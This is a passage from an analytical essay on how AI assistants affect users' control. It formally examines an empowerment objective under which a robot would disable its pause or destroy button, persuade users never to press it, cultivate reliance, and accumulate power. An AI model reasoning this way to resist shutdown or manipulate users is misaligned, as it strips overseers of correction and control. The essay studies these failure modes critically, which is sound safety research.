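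He names two drawbacks of relying on a proxy. It limits what people can do themselves, and it makes their security depend on the proxy's competence and favour. Reliance can also sustain itself. People who doubt their ability hand over control, which gives them fewer chances to build the skill and presumably more reason to doubt themselves next time.

Bandura describes experiments in which Suzanne Miller and her colleagues led some people to believe that they coped unusually well. These people dealt with a threat themselves, while people who believed they were less skilled readily let someone else do it. Those who handed over control got the protection without the stress, while the person in charge did the work and worried about failing. Since belief alone produced the difference, a user may hand over a task just because an assistant seems more competent than she is.

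The economists James Foster and Christopher Handy use the term "external capability" for an ability that a person has only through a relationship with someone else. For example, a man who cannot read may still be able to deal with his post because his daughter reads it to him. His ability is real, and any measure that ignored it would misdescribe his life. But it consists partly of her ability to read, and he loses it if she moves away or they quarrel. He depends on her willingness to help, which makes his position different from that of someone who needs a ramp or a road.

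Green (2025), in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, fears that AI will turn most human abilities into something like this. People would choose their goals without understanding how they are achieved. He borrows an idea from Alexandre Kojève's reading of Hegel, that a master who can achieve nothing without the slave's work is effectively the slave's slave. This goes too far, since the independent living movement has good grounds for denying that relying on a helper is servitude. But someone who employs a driver or a personal assistant can usually dismiss the helper and find another, while an AI's user may not be able to replace the AI.

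### Four tests for delegated control

An AI that does whatever its user asks, for as long as its developer allows, is like Sen's servants in that it obeys, and like his volunteers in that its help can be withdrawn. The arguments so far suggest four tests for control through a helper: the helper does whatever the person asks, it cannot withdraw at will, the person can replace it, and she can check what it does.

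The **obedience** test comes from Pettit's requirement that a preference should decide the outcome whatever its content. Suppose a shopping assistant will order from any of the eight shops in town except one that competes with the assistant's maker. A man who likes only the other seven gets everything he asks for, but only because his tastes happen to suit the maker. Measured in bits, the restriction reduces his control only from 3 (log₂ 8) to about 2.8 (log₂ 7). But the loss matters a great deal if the eighth shop is the only one that sells his mother's medicine.

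The obvious objection is that nobody should build a helper that obeys every order, since one that would empty a neighbour's bank account on request adds to one person's power by taking away another's. The republican definition of domination suggests a weaker test. A helper may refuse an order, but only under public rules that protect other people and apply equally to every user, not because obeying would hurt its owner's business. Users would still depend on whoever writes those rules.

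Suppose a neighbour drives a woman to dialysis three times a week. He has never missed a day, but because he could stop at any time, she laughs at his jokes and doesn't mention that he drives too fast. If the hospital were legally required to provide her transport, she could complain about the driver without losing her ride.

But a neighbour who isn't allowed to stop is no longer a volunteer, and security for the woman could mean servitude for the neighbour. The usual solution is to give the duty to an organisation such as a hospital, which has to send another driver if one resigns. Using a machine may remove the worry about servitude, but the company that runs it can still have good reasons to stop, for example if the machine turns out to be dangerous or costs more to run than anyone will pay. It seems reasonable to ask the company for notice and a stated reason, but not for a promise to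 continue forever.

Someone also has to enforce the duty. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that citizens who are strong enough to resist their government are also strong enough to dominate any individual among them. A regulator would raise a similar problem, because if it can make a company keep serving a customer, it might well be able to make the company stop.

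A threat to withdraw help loses much of its force if the person can replace the helper. Suppose a rival assistant could repair the woman's roof and file her taxes but not move her savings. Losing her present assistant would then take her from 6 bits to 5 instead of 3, so its owner would have less leverage over her. This is why direct payments help even though no individual helper has a duty to stay.

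But the best helpers are the hardest to replace. After a year, a personal assistant knows things about an employer that a stranger would need another year to learn. An AI with years of a user's records has the same advantage unless the user can take the records elsewhere. The alternatives also have to be independent. Eight assistants that all run on one company's model would refuse the same requests and could all stop working on the same day. Competing companies also have to stay in business, and they may not if nearly everyone uses the same assistant.

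Virtual control depends on being able to notice mistakes. Suppose a man signs a lease in a language he cannot read, relying on a translation by the landlord's nephew. Even if the translation is perfect, he has no control over its accuracy unless he can have somebody else check it against the lease.

But people delegate mostly because they lack the time or knowledge to do the job themselves. Someone who could check every line of the lease would not need a translator. The user can check part of the work or pay for a second opinion, but the same four tests apply to whoever gives it. An auditor whom the developer pays and can dismiss may do little for the user. Green points out that a human who takes over a job can normally explain how they do it, but we cannot assume that an AI can. Some AI systems are useful because they do jobs too large for any human.

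By these tests, Sen's woman with servants is less secure than she looks. Her servants obey her and, on the republican reading, cannot simply refuse to come. But if nobody else in the district would work for her, or if she cannot tell when her servants overcharge her for the taxi, she has weaker control than a woman who hires helpers with a direct payment and can take a dispute to court.

### When access to an AI ends

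Many AI systems run on the developer's computers, so the developer can end a user's access without touching anything the user owns. This happened, or nearly happened, several times in 2026.

OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Cursor makes a code editor in which programmers can have AI models write and change software for them. A programmer who used OpenAI's models through Cursor had no say in who owned the company, but her access depended on it. Bandura distinguishes control over outcomes from control over the social systems that prescribe what the outcomes will be. The programmer had control over outcomes as long as the models did what she asked, but she had no control over the social systems that determined whether she could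 use them.

Her arrangement therefore fails the test of withdrawal, though eleven weeks' notice is much better than none. How much she loses depends on how well she can replace it. If another developer's model does her work as well in the same editor, or if she can move her projects to an editor that still offers OpenAI's models, she loses some time and has to change a few habits. A company that has built its own tools around using OpenAI's models in Cursor stands to lose more.

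When OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, users could still give orders to a different model, which may well have been better at many tasks. But OpenAI also supplied the replacement, so users were no less dependent on the company. The change also made answers harder to check, because someone who has learned which of a model's answers to trust has to learn this again for its successor, and may not notice the few tasks at which the successor is worse.

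The suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 is a different kind of withdrawal because a suspended model may come back. To decide sensibly whether to wait or move their work elsewhere, users need to know why the model is unavailable and for how long. A developer can have excellent reasons to suspend a model, and a rule against ever doing so would be bad. Republican theorists would ask whether the developer has to give its reasons and whether users can contest them, as De Wispelaere and Casassas propose for disability services. If the developer can suspend the model for any reason or none, the model's users are in the same position as the oil ruler's subjects, even if suspensions are rare.

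## How counting the AI's help rewards protecting and enlarging the AI

When a developer suspends an assistant, its users' total power falls to what they can do without it. An AI whose objective is to keep that power high therefore has a reason to avoid suspension, even if nobody gave it a goal of surviving. It also has a reason to become more capable.

### The argument step by step

1. The objective scores a person's total power over time.
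2. The AI's help makes her total power greater than her independent power.
3. If the AI stops, nothing else takes over its work, so she has only her independent power until it starts again.
4. A more capable AI that still followed her requests would increase her total power further.
5. The AI can predict these effects, and it can influence whether it keeps running and how capable it becomes.
6. The AI tends to choose whatever gives the higher score.

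It follows that, other things being equal, the AI will tend to keep itself running and make itself more capable.

Premise 1 is a definition, and a designer could choose a different one. Premise 6 is a definition in Heitzig and Potham's theory, where the robot follows a rule that makes higher-scoring actions more likely, but for a trained AI it is a prediction that could be false. The other premises are claims about the world. Premise 2 is true of any useful assistant. Premise 3 is false, or partly false, if a rival assistant can step in. Premise 4 fails if the person cannot find the right order among so many. Engineers can do most about premise 5, for example by putting the off switch where the AI cannot reach it.

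Heitzig and Potham accept much of the conclusion and expect their robot to "protect its own existence and functionality". The evidence is still theoretical. In the learning experiment in their 2025 paper, a simulated robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the human's way in all five training runs, but the simulation had no button for stopping the robot.

### How it differs from the general argument about power

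The argument resembles a better-known one based on instrumental convergence, the thesis that Cannell's proposal started from. That thesis also predicts that an AI with almost any long-term goal would seek power for itself. In Stuart Russell's example, even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has to survive long enough to fetch it.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues stated the thesis mathematically. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains, they defined the power of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. They proved that, in many environments, the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards high-power states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes power in this sense as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, which is very close to what Heitzig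 and Potham want an AI to increase for people.

Philosophers have questioned how much the theorems show. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither they nor the informal arguments establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support fears of existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much. One difficulty is that situations cannot always be ranked by power. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can, each with an advantage the other lacks. He also reports critics' objection that the theorems' generality depends on an assumption about how likely each reward function is.

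The argument about empowerment objectives does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. Turner and colleagues averaged over reward functions to draw conclusions about AIs whose goals nobody knows. Here the designer has written down the objective, so anyone can work out what it rewards. However, the conclusion applies only to AIs that score total power.

### A pause button and a destroy button

Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 10 states when a robot with their objective would let a person stop it. The person has *y* bits of power while the robot is active and *x* bits while it isn't, so the uplift is *y* − *x*. The robot decides whether a pause button and a destroy button work. Each working button gives her one extra bit, because it adds a yes-or-no choice about whether the robot runs.

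The robot assumes that in each period she will want it paused with probability *p*, whatever she wanted in the period before. It also discounts the future, giving each period a weight *γ* times that of the previous one. With this weighting, it expects to spend a share *γp* of its future paused if the button works. Write *R*(*b*) for the reward in a period when she has *b* bits. The robot does better by leaving the pause button on if

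$$(1-\gamma p)\,R(y+1)+\gamma p\,R(x+1) > R(y)$$

The left side is the average reward with a working button. The right side is the reward with both buttons disabled, when she has *y* bits in every period and no say over whether the robot runs.

If the reward were simply the number of bits, the condition would reduce to *γp*(*y* − *x*) < 1, because the button adds one bit in every period but removes the whole uplift in the periods when she has pressed it. Heitzig and Potham reach the same rule as an approximation when *x* and *y* are large. With *y* at 100, *x* at 90 and *γ* at 0.99, the robot leaves the button on under this rule if *p* is below about 0.10. In their numerical simulation of the same case, the limit is about 1/11.

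So a person who wants the robot paused one day in twenty keeps her pause button, and a person who wants it paused one day in five loses it. With an uplift of 50 bits instead of 10, the rule lowers the limit to about 0.02. (The approximation is poor when *x* is only half of *y*, and the full formula in the appendix gives 0.01.)

The destroy button fares much worse because destruction is permanent. If the person will hardly ever pause the robot, their approximation for leaving both buttons on is

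$$\gamma q\,(1+y-x) < 1-\gamma$$

where *q* is the probability in each period that she destroys the robot. With an uplift of 10 bits and *γ* at 0.99, *q* has to be below about 0.0009. A pause costs her the robot's help only while it lasts, but destruction costs her that help in every later period, and a discount factor of 0.99 makes those later periods worth about a hundred present ones. If *γ* were 0.999, the limit would be roughly ten times lower. A more far-sighted robot is therefore less willing to let anyone destroy it.

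### Recalculating the limit

The figures above depend on the form of *R*, and here the appendix does not match the main text. The appendix makes the reward a power of the number of bits, so that with an exponent of 1 it is −1/*b*. But the long-term objective in the main text makes the reward exponential in bits. For one person and an exponent of 1, it is

$$R(b)=-2^{-b}$$

Under this reward, each bit she loses doubles the penalty. Putting it into the inequality and multiplying through by 2 to the power *y* + 1 gives a different condition:

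$$\gamma p < \frac{1}{2^{\,y-x}-1}$$

For an uplift of 10 bits, the right side is 1/1023. The robot would then leave the pause button on only if *p* were below about 0.001, a hundredth of the limit under Heitzig and Potham's rule. The table shows results for the three versions with *γ* at 0.99, starting with the woman whose assistant raised her from 3 bits to 6. The last column is a recalculation that appears in neither of Heitzig and Potham's papers.

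| Bits without and with the AI | Approximate rule | Full appendix formula | Exponential reward of the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 90 and 100 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 50 and 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0000000000000009 |

The mismatch probably comes from a change of units. In the 2025 version of the same model, Heitzig and Potham measured *x* and *y* as effective numbers of attainable goals. A person with *b* bits has 2 to the power *b* attainable goals, so −1/*x* is the right reward in those units. The 2026 version measures *x* and *y* in bits but seems to have kept the old formula. If 90 and 100 are numbers of goals, the robot adds only about 0.15 bits to its user's power, which is too little for anyone to depend on it.

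Proposition 10 still holds as worded after the recalculation, because it is only the general claim that the robot enables the pause button unless *p*, *q* or the uplift is too large. The recalculation changes what counts as too large. Doubling the uplift halves the robot's tolerance for being paused under the approximate rule, whereas each extra *bit* of uplift roughly halves it under the exponential reward. The destroy button is affected too. With an uplift of 10 bits and a person who never pauses the robot, *q* would have to be below about 2.5 in a million to avoid being too large.

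An exponent of 1 is also somewhat lenient. Heitzig and Potham used 1.1 in their 2025 experiment, and that exponent would lower the limit on *p* for a 10-bit uplift to about 0.0006.

Real assistants have many users, few of whom can switch the assistant off for everyone. Suppose a thousand people each gain 3 bits from one AI and only one of them has a pause button. Heitzig and Potham's objective adds up the penalties across people, so a pause takes 3 bits from each of the thousand, while the button gives one person one extra bit. With the same exponential reward, the limit on *p* falls from 0.14 to about 1 in 14,000.

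### Which kind of power the AI would add

An AI with effort to spare could raise *y* by learning to do something new for the person, or raise *x* by enabling her to do herself something it already does for her. Suppose that raising either by one bit takes the same effort.

With the pause button on, raising *x* helps only in the paused periods, but it helps a lot then because the penalty is steepest when the person has few bits. Under the exponential reward, an extra bit of independent power is worth more than an extra bit from the AI if *γp* is above 1/(2^(*y*−*x*) + 1). But the robot disables the button once *γp* is above 1/(2^(*y*−*x*) − 1), and her independent power then no longer affects its score. For an uplift of 10 bits, these limits are 1/1025 and 1/1023. The robot leaves the button on and prefers to strengthen the person only in the tiny range between them. Below that range, it prefers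 to make itself more capable.

The objective doesn't reward making her weaker. Lowering *x* reduces the score slightly while the button works and has no effect once it stops working. The uplift grows because the objective rewards the AI for raising *y* but barely rewards it for raising *x*.

### Inadvertent power seeking

An AI can also gather power that adds nothing to anyone's score, which Heitzig and Potham call inadvertent power seeking. Their everyday example is a robot that does research and tells people what it finds. If people cannot understand some of the findings, only the robot can use them.

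In a full model in the 2025 supplement, Heitzig and Potham imagine a person, a robot, and a row of closed boxes of switches, each of which controls a separate aspect of the world. In every box, the person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and the robot can read the others. Only the robot can open the boxes. It cannot talk, and the person can use only the switches it hands her.

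The robot opens a box, hands over the switches whose labels she can read, and goes on to the next box. It keeps the rest, because handing over switches that are useless to her would delay her next gain. If each box holds ten switches and she can read the labels on four, after five boxes she has twenty switches and the robot has thirty. The robot doesn't flip its switches, because it doesn't know how she would want them set and flipping them would also take time. But it would flip all the switches it kept from one box if that were the only way to open the next.

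The robot's thirty switches do not count towards the person's power because she cannot tell it what to do with them. If she could ask the robot to flip any switch, all fifty would count as hers. Her total power would rise by 50 bits, 30 of which would disappear whenever the robot was paused. By the exponential formula, the robot would then disable its pause button unless *p* were below about one in a billion. So counting AI-mediated control makes the robot's objective reward power that the robot had gathered as a by-product, and gives the robot a much stronger reason to stay on.

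In another variant, some of the switches destroy the world, and later boxes contain more of them. The robot sometimes picks a lower-scoring action, so it allows for the chance of flipping a destructive switch by mistake. Eventually this risk outweighs what the next box would add to the person's power, so the robot does best to stop opening boxes. The objective therefore does limit the robot's own power once that power endangers people, if the robot recognises the danger.

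### When the AI cannot reach the switch

If engineers build a pause button that the robot cannot disable, part of premise 5 no longer holds. But the probability *p* still depends on a person, and the robot may be able to influence her.

By the exponential formula, a robot with an uplift of 10 bits and a *p* of 0.05 would gain about 4.7 bits of long-term score by disabling the button and about 5.7 bits by persuading her never to press it. Persuasion scores one bit higher because the measure counts what she could do, and she could still press the button even though she never does.

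Heitzig and Potham treat *p* as fixed, but they expect some manipulation. In one of their examples, two people can each cooperate or defect, and the robot lets each wrongly believe that the other will defect. This makes both cooperate, which gives them more power overall than correct beliefs would.

Oberman shows how an adviser can benefit over time from influence over a user. His adviser can only talk, and users follow its advice a certain fraction of the time. It is rewarded for the user's approval rather than for empowerment, but it faces a similar choice between giving the most helpful answer now and giving a slightly less helpful one that makes the user rely on it more. In his numerical example, the less helpful answer lowers approval by 0.1 units and closes 1% of the remaining distance to complete reliance. If the user does not yet rely on the adviser at all, this adds 0.01 units of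 approval in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the adviser needs fifteen later rounds to make up the loss, so it cultivates reliance only in conversations of at least sixteen rounds.

A check at launch would miss this, because the adviser's own answers change how much people rely on it. Oberman's point also applies to the pause button. An assistant with an uplift of 3 bits would leave the button enabled for a person who pauses it 5% of the time. If the assistant later adds 7 bits to that uplift, under the same objective it would disable the button or influence the person. Testing the button on the first day would not reveal either behavior.

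### Does the pause button's own value protect it?

Heitzig and Potham have several answers to the worry about self-protection, and each can be tested on an AI that overestimates its own value. Suppose the woman's assistant really raises her empowerment from 3 bits to 6, but it estimates the gain at 10 bits because it underestimates how well she manages alone or overestimates how well it does its job. She wants it paused 5% of the time.

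Their first answer is built into the measure. Being able to pause the AI counts as power, so the AI lowers its score by taking that ability away. This works for an accurate assistant, which would leave the pause button on for anyone who pauses it less than 14% of the time. But the button is worth one bit however much the AI helps her, while the loss from a pause grows with the uplift. For the overrated assistant, the limit is 0.1%, so it disables the button.

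Once the robot has disabled the button, it may never find out that it was wrong, because the best evidence about what she can do without it would come from periods when it is off. The robot also forms no beliefs about what she wants, so in this model her attempt to stop it counts only as an expected loss of help. If she starts pausing it more often because it keeps making mistakes, *p* rises and the robot becomes more likely to disable the button.

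The button's value also depends on which goals the designer lists. Control over whether the robot is running counts as much as control over whether the front door is locked, even though the first is a safeguard against the robot's errors.

### Commitments and confirmation

Heitzig and Potham also show that their robot gains by making binding commitments. A person who knows how the robot will react can plan better, which raises her chance of attaining her goals. In an example from their 2025 supplement, a robot can do one of two tasks, and a person can press one of two buttons. If the robot commits to a task for each button, a fully rational person has 1 bit. If it just does one of the tasks, she has 0 bits. If it plans to react to the buttons but doesn't say how, she can only guess, and with their preferred settings she has −1 bit.

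This is an advantage over channel capacity, which gives a robot no reason to explain its buttons. But the proof shows that a fully maximising robot should commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. If that policy includes disabling the destroy button, the robot commits to disabling it. She will know what to expect, which helps, but she still can't stop it. The overrated assistant would bind itself to a policy based on a false estimate, and that would be hard to undo when better evidence arrives.

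Asking for confirmation protects against a different kind of error. If a person gives the wrong one of two orders 10% of the time, and her own discount factor is 0.99, a robot that obeys immediately leaves her with a capability of about 0.89 for each goal. Asking once raises this to about 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly because of the delay, so the robot asks once and then obeys.

So the robot checks whether she meant what she said, but nothing makes it check its estimate of its own usefulness. The overrated assistant could even gain by asking "Are you sure?" before every pause, because it would stay on a little longer each time, and it values that extra time at 10 bits.

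### How much soft maximisation helps

Heitzig and Potham do not want the robot always to choose the highest-scoring action. They intend it to maximise softly, so that better actions are more likely but others remain possible. They give the right reason for this, which is that some actions will only *seem* to empower people, because the world model is wrong or the measure has missed something. For two actions with long-term scores *L*₁ and *L*₂, the odds are

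$$\frac{\Pr(\text{first action})}{\Pr(\text{second action})}=2^{\beta(L_1-L_2)}$$

The parameter *β* sets how strongly the robot prefers better actions. When *β* is zero, the robot chooses at random, and as *β* grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action. Heitzig and Potham set *β* to 5 in their 2025 experiment.

Suppose the woman's assistant decides once and for all whether to leave the pause button on, using the exponential reward and a *β* of 5. An accurate assistant leaves it on about 88% of the time. The overrated one rates disabling the button 4.7 bits higher than leaving it on, so it leaves the button on in about one in eleven million choices. Lowering *β* to 1 would raise that to about 4%, but the accurate assistant would then leave the button on only 60% of the time.

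Soft maximisation therefore helps when the AI is slightly wrong or when the options are nearly equal. It does little against a large error, because the odds of choosing each option depend on the same mistaken scores. Lowering *β* far enough to matter makes the robot erratic in everything else it does, including which switches it flips. Heitzig and Potham suggest a partial remedy in which the robot plans as if it will make many mistakes later but makes few when it acts. This would make it more cautious about dangerous switches, but would not correct the value it places on itself.

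They also mention using human power as a constraint instead of maximising it. The AI would work on other tasks, as long as its actions did not reduce people's power in the long run. This removes much of the AI's reward for growing, but the AI still has a reason to protect itself, because a pause lowers the woman's power. If her pause button starts out disabled and exactly the same condition as before holds, one version of the constraint forbids the AI to enable it.

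### Whether self-protection would be bad

Finally, Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether it is undesirable for a robot to refuse to be paused or to gain more power than the people around it. The robot does these things only when they increase human power as their objective measures it.

Heitzig and Potham are plainly right in some cases. If an AI is driving a car at speed, a passenger should not be able to switch it off with one careless tap. Many machines already have interlocks for this reason. But engineers decide in advance when an interlock applies, and someone other than the machine can test whether they chose well. Heitzig and Potham's robot makes that decision itself, based on its own estimate of how much people need it.

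The overrated assistant also meets Heitzig and Potham's condition, because by its own calculation the woman has more power with the button disabled, but in fact she loses about 0.6 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, and so "wishful thinking", and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. Until someone can check the AI's estimate from outside, though, the condition "only when it increases human power" requires only that the AI predict an increase.

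An accurate AI raises a harder question, since people really would have more power by the measure. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that an AI's gaining power does not by itself show that humans lose any. A good basketball coach has power over the players, with their consent and for their benefit, and it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power to AI:

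- **Incapacitation:** they can no longer build decent lives for themselves.
- **Domination:** the AI has illegitimate power over them.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Rising total power is good evidence against incapacitation, since the person with the boxes can do more each time the robot opens one. But it is much weaker evidence against domination. A robot that can disable its own pause button has power over her that she cannot check, which Pettit already counts as domination, even if the robot never acts against her. Bales focuses on cases where an AI actually uses such power, and by that standard a robot that keeps to its objective and serves her well does not dominate her.

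Disenfranchisement depends on how the switches are divided and who decides about them. After five boxes, the person controls twenty aspects of the world and the robot controls thirty. Her score is higher than ever, but the robot could now determine more of what happens than she could.

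## Measuring what the person could do without the AI

An AI that maximises total power has little reason to raise a person's independent power, because that power counts only while she has the AI paused. A designer can change this by adding independent power directly to the objective, but must first decide what "without the AI" means.

### What each quantity rewards

Let *y* again be a person's total power in bits and *x* her independent power, so the uplift is *y* − *x*. A designer can use the same measure for both, calculating *y* with the AI following its policy and *x* with the AI removed from the model.

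The woman in the example has 6 bits with her assistant and 3 without it. Suppose she works her heating and her front-door lock through another company's app, and walks the dog herself. Independent power means power without this particular AI, not power without any help, so the app counts towards her 3 bits. The assistant now has time for one of three projects:

- It improves itself, so that it can also renew her car insurance on request.
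- It teaches her to file her own taxes.
- It gets the rival app closed, perhaps by undercutting its price, and takes over the heating and the lock.

| | Total power | Independent power | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Improve the AI | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Teach her | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Close the rival app | 6 | 1 | 5 |

An AI that maximises a person's total power improves itself, one that maximises her independent power teaches her, and one that maximises uplift closes the app. Closing the app gives her nothing she didn't already have, and if the assistant ever stops, she can only decide whether the dog gets a walk.

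Uplift is often the right measure of how much good an AI does. A company that wants to know whether its product is useful, for example, should compare what people can do with and without it. But uplift is an unsafe target for an AI that can affect a person's independent power, *x*, because the AI gains as much from removing one bit of *x* as from adding one bit of total power. If the designer instead measured *x* as 3 bits on the first day and always subtracted that same 3, the AI would rank its options exactly as if it were maximising total power.

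Closing the app doesn't change her total power, which is 6 bits either way. This is weak protection, because an AI that maximised total power would close the app if its former customers brought in data that made the assistant slightly better.

Independent power counts the lasting results of a robot's help. Unlike channel capacity, it distinguishes a robot that clears a hallway from one that carries a person down it, and a robot that permanently switches off a laser from one that stands in the beam.

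An AI that maximised only what a person could do without it would get no credit for being available to help her later. It might refuse to do her taxes so that she had to learn to do them herself. It would also do the least for people who can never manage a task alone.

### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers who study side effects have already compared several baselines. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted to stop an AI from disrupting things its task did not require it to touch, such as a vase in its way. They subtract a penalty from the AI's reward based on how far the present state of the world differs from a baseline state. In their preferred version, the penalty is the average loss in how easily the AI can reach other states. This resembles counting attainable goals, but Heitzig and Potham point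 out that it counts what the AI can still reach rather than what a person can.

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the AI started, but this baseline can lead the AI to interfere with people. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The AI's only task was to walk to a goal square. But once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. With two of the three ways of measuring the difference from that state, the AI took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

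An assistant that had to keep its user's independent power at the level it was on the first day would interfere in the same way. If she moved to the city and decided to sell her car, the assistant would score higher by talking her out of the sale.

A second baseline is the world in which the AI has done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the AI leaves the sushi alone. But this baseline can make an AI undo its own work. In another simulation, the AI got a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. In several versions it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because that would have happened without the AI.

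The baseline that Krakovna and colleagues prefer is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing at its latest step only. It avoided both faults in these simulations, which were small grids meant as a proof of concept. To catch delayed effects, they also forecast what would follow each action if the AI did nothing afterwards. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) discusses a remaining difficulty. An AI that has set some harm in motion ought to stop it later, but a baseline that is reset at every step already includes the harm, so the AI gains nothing by stopping it.

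Loss of skill is a delayed effect of this kind. If an assistant reduces its user's independent power by 1 bit over ten years, the average daily loss is less than 0.0003 bits. A forecast would have to be extraordinarily precise to detect it.

### Four meanings of "without the AI"

We could measure a person's independent power in at least four baseline scenarios: the AI was never built, it exists but is now off, it is running but malfunctioning, or the next-best helper has taken its place.

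Two examples show how much the choice matters. A man who lost a leg above the knee walks on a powered artificial knee, whose software sets how far the joint bends at each step. A woman has had an assistant handle her letters, money and travel for ten years. Both have 6 bits of total power. The figures for their independent power are invented, but the order within each column is plausible.

| Baseline | Prosthesis user | Ten-year user |
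|---|---|---|
| Nobody built the AI | 4 | 4 |
| The AI is off now | 1 | 2 |
| The AI malfunctions | 0 | 1 |
| The next-best helper replaces it | 5 | 5 |

So the uplift on a single day can range from 1 to 6 bits for the man and from 1 to 5 bits for the woman.

If nobody had built the powered knee, the man would be used to walking on a plain mechanical one. If the software shuts down while he is crossing a road, he can do almost nothing until someone brings him crutches. A month later, he could get around on them fairly well. The "off now" figure therefore means little unless the designer also states how long the person has had to adjust.

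This baseline is also a poor guide to what the knee's software should do for him. An AI that maximised his power with the knee off would have him practise on crutches, which he may hardly ever need. Clark and Chalmers's argument about Otto's notebook also implies that the knee is part of him, so measuring his power with it off leaves out part of him.

The malfunction baseline is more useful to him. If his knee buckles when its software fails, he falls, but if it locks straight, he can limp to the pavement. Engineers can increase his power under this baseline without him having to learn anything.

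The ten-year user had 3 bits of independent power on the day she started and has 2 now. Her uplift, measured against "off now", has risen from 3 bits to 4 only because she lost that bit of independent power. The assistant does no more for her than it did at first. An annual report that gave only the uplift would make her loss look like progress.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with an AI that is driving a car on a winding road. If the AI does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats does no harm, so the AI isn't penalized for it. They suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but find it hard to define such a baseline without knowing the task. Switching off the woman's assistant after ten years is like the crash, in that almost anything the assistant does looks good by comparison.

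Comparing her with how she would have fared if nobody had built the AI reveals the loss. She would have kept her old skills and might have learned to file her taxes, so the AI really adds 2 bits, not 4. But nobody can observe how those ten years would have gone. Researchers could compare her with similar people who never used an assistant, but those people still live in a world where others do. If her bank closed its branches because most customers had assistants, people without assistants lost the branches too.

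This baseline also wouldn't work as part of an objective, because nothing the AI does can change what would have happened without it. Under this definition, teaching the woman to file her taxes doesn't increase her independent power, because nobody would have taught her without the AI. An auditor can still use the baseline to judge the AI.

A malfunctioning assistant may leave her worse off than having no assistant, because it still has her passwords and can pay the wrong people while she believes everything is in order.

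She would lose only 1 bit if a rival assistant took over. That loss is also the best indication of the present developer's leverage over her. An AI that maximised her power under this baseline would make her records easy to transfer, but it would have little reason to teach her anything.

"Off now" is probably the best of the four to use as an objective, provided that the designer allows a fixed period for adjustment and counts the helpers who would be available by then. The AI can affect this number, and the ways to raise it are mostly good for the person. The designer should also check the malfunction case separately, because a person can have a good fallback and still be hurt before reaching it.

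### Comparing goal by goal

The number of bits doesn't show which outcomes a person controls. Krakovna and colleagues noticed this when they considered penalising losses of empowerment. If an AI replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, the number of reachable states could stay the same, and the AI would not be penalised for the loss of the sushi. Likewise, if the woman lost control of her front door and gained control of her garden lights, her independent power would still be 3 bits.

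Non-obstruction is a test from AI safety research that avoids this by checking goals one at a time. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals *S* if turning it on makes the person no worse at attaining any of them:

$$V_g(\text{on}) \ge V_g(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } g \text{ in } S$$

Here *V* is how well the person would do at goal *g* if she had that goal, given the plans she is actually able to make. An assistant that took away her front door and gave her garden lights would fail the test. An assistant that persuaded every user to move to the same bank would also fail, because people who would have preferred another bank do worse with the assistant on.

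However, all three of the assistant's projects pass the non-obstruction test, including closing the rival app. She could have controlled the heating, the lock and the dog's walk if nobody had turned the assistant on, and with it on she can still control all of these and more. Non-obstruction protects a person's total power to achieve each goal, but it doesn't protect their independence if the comparison assumes that the AI keeps working.

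The test is also easy to pass when the alternative is bad. The user who has had an assistant for ten years would do better with almost any assistant than with none, so the comparison has to start from the day she first turned hers on.

The result of the test depends heavily on which goals are in the set. Every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever turns on an AI, so no AI can pass unless the designer leaves that goal out. But some people seriously want to live without depending on an AI, which is a similar goal. If the designer includes it, an assistant that closes the rival app fails.

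The project also fails the test if there is any chance that the developer will end the service. With the app closed, the woman can no longer be sure of being able to heat her house, but without the assistant she would have been sure of it. Improving the AI and teaching her still pass, because the app remains available in both cases.

### Mixing total and independent power

Non-obstruction only sorts actions into those that pass and those that fail. To rank them, a designer can give the AI a probability *d* that it will be unavailable and have it maximise the average number of bits:

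$$M = (1-d)\,y + d\,x = y - d\,(y-x)$$

The right-hand form is total power minus a penalty on uplift. When *d* is 0 the AI maximises total power, and when *d* is 1 it maximises independent power. No probability *d* makes the AI maximise uplift, because that would need a negative weight on *x*.

| *d* | Do nothing | Improve the AI | Teach her | Close the rival app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
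| 0.01 | 5.97 | 6.96 | 5.98 | 5.95 |
| 0.1 | 5.70 | 6.60 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| 0.8 | 3.60 | 3.80 | 4.40 | 2.00 |

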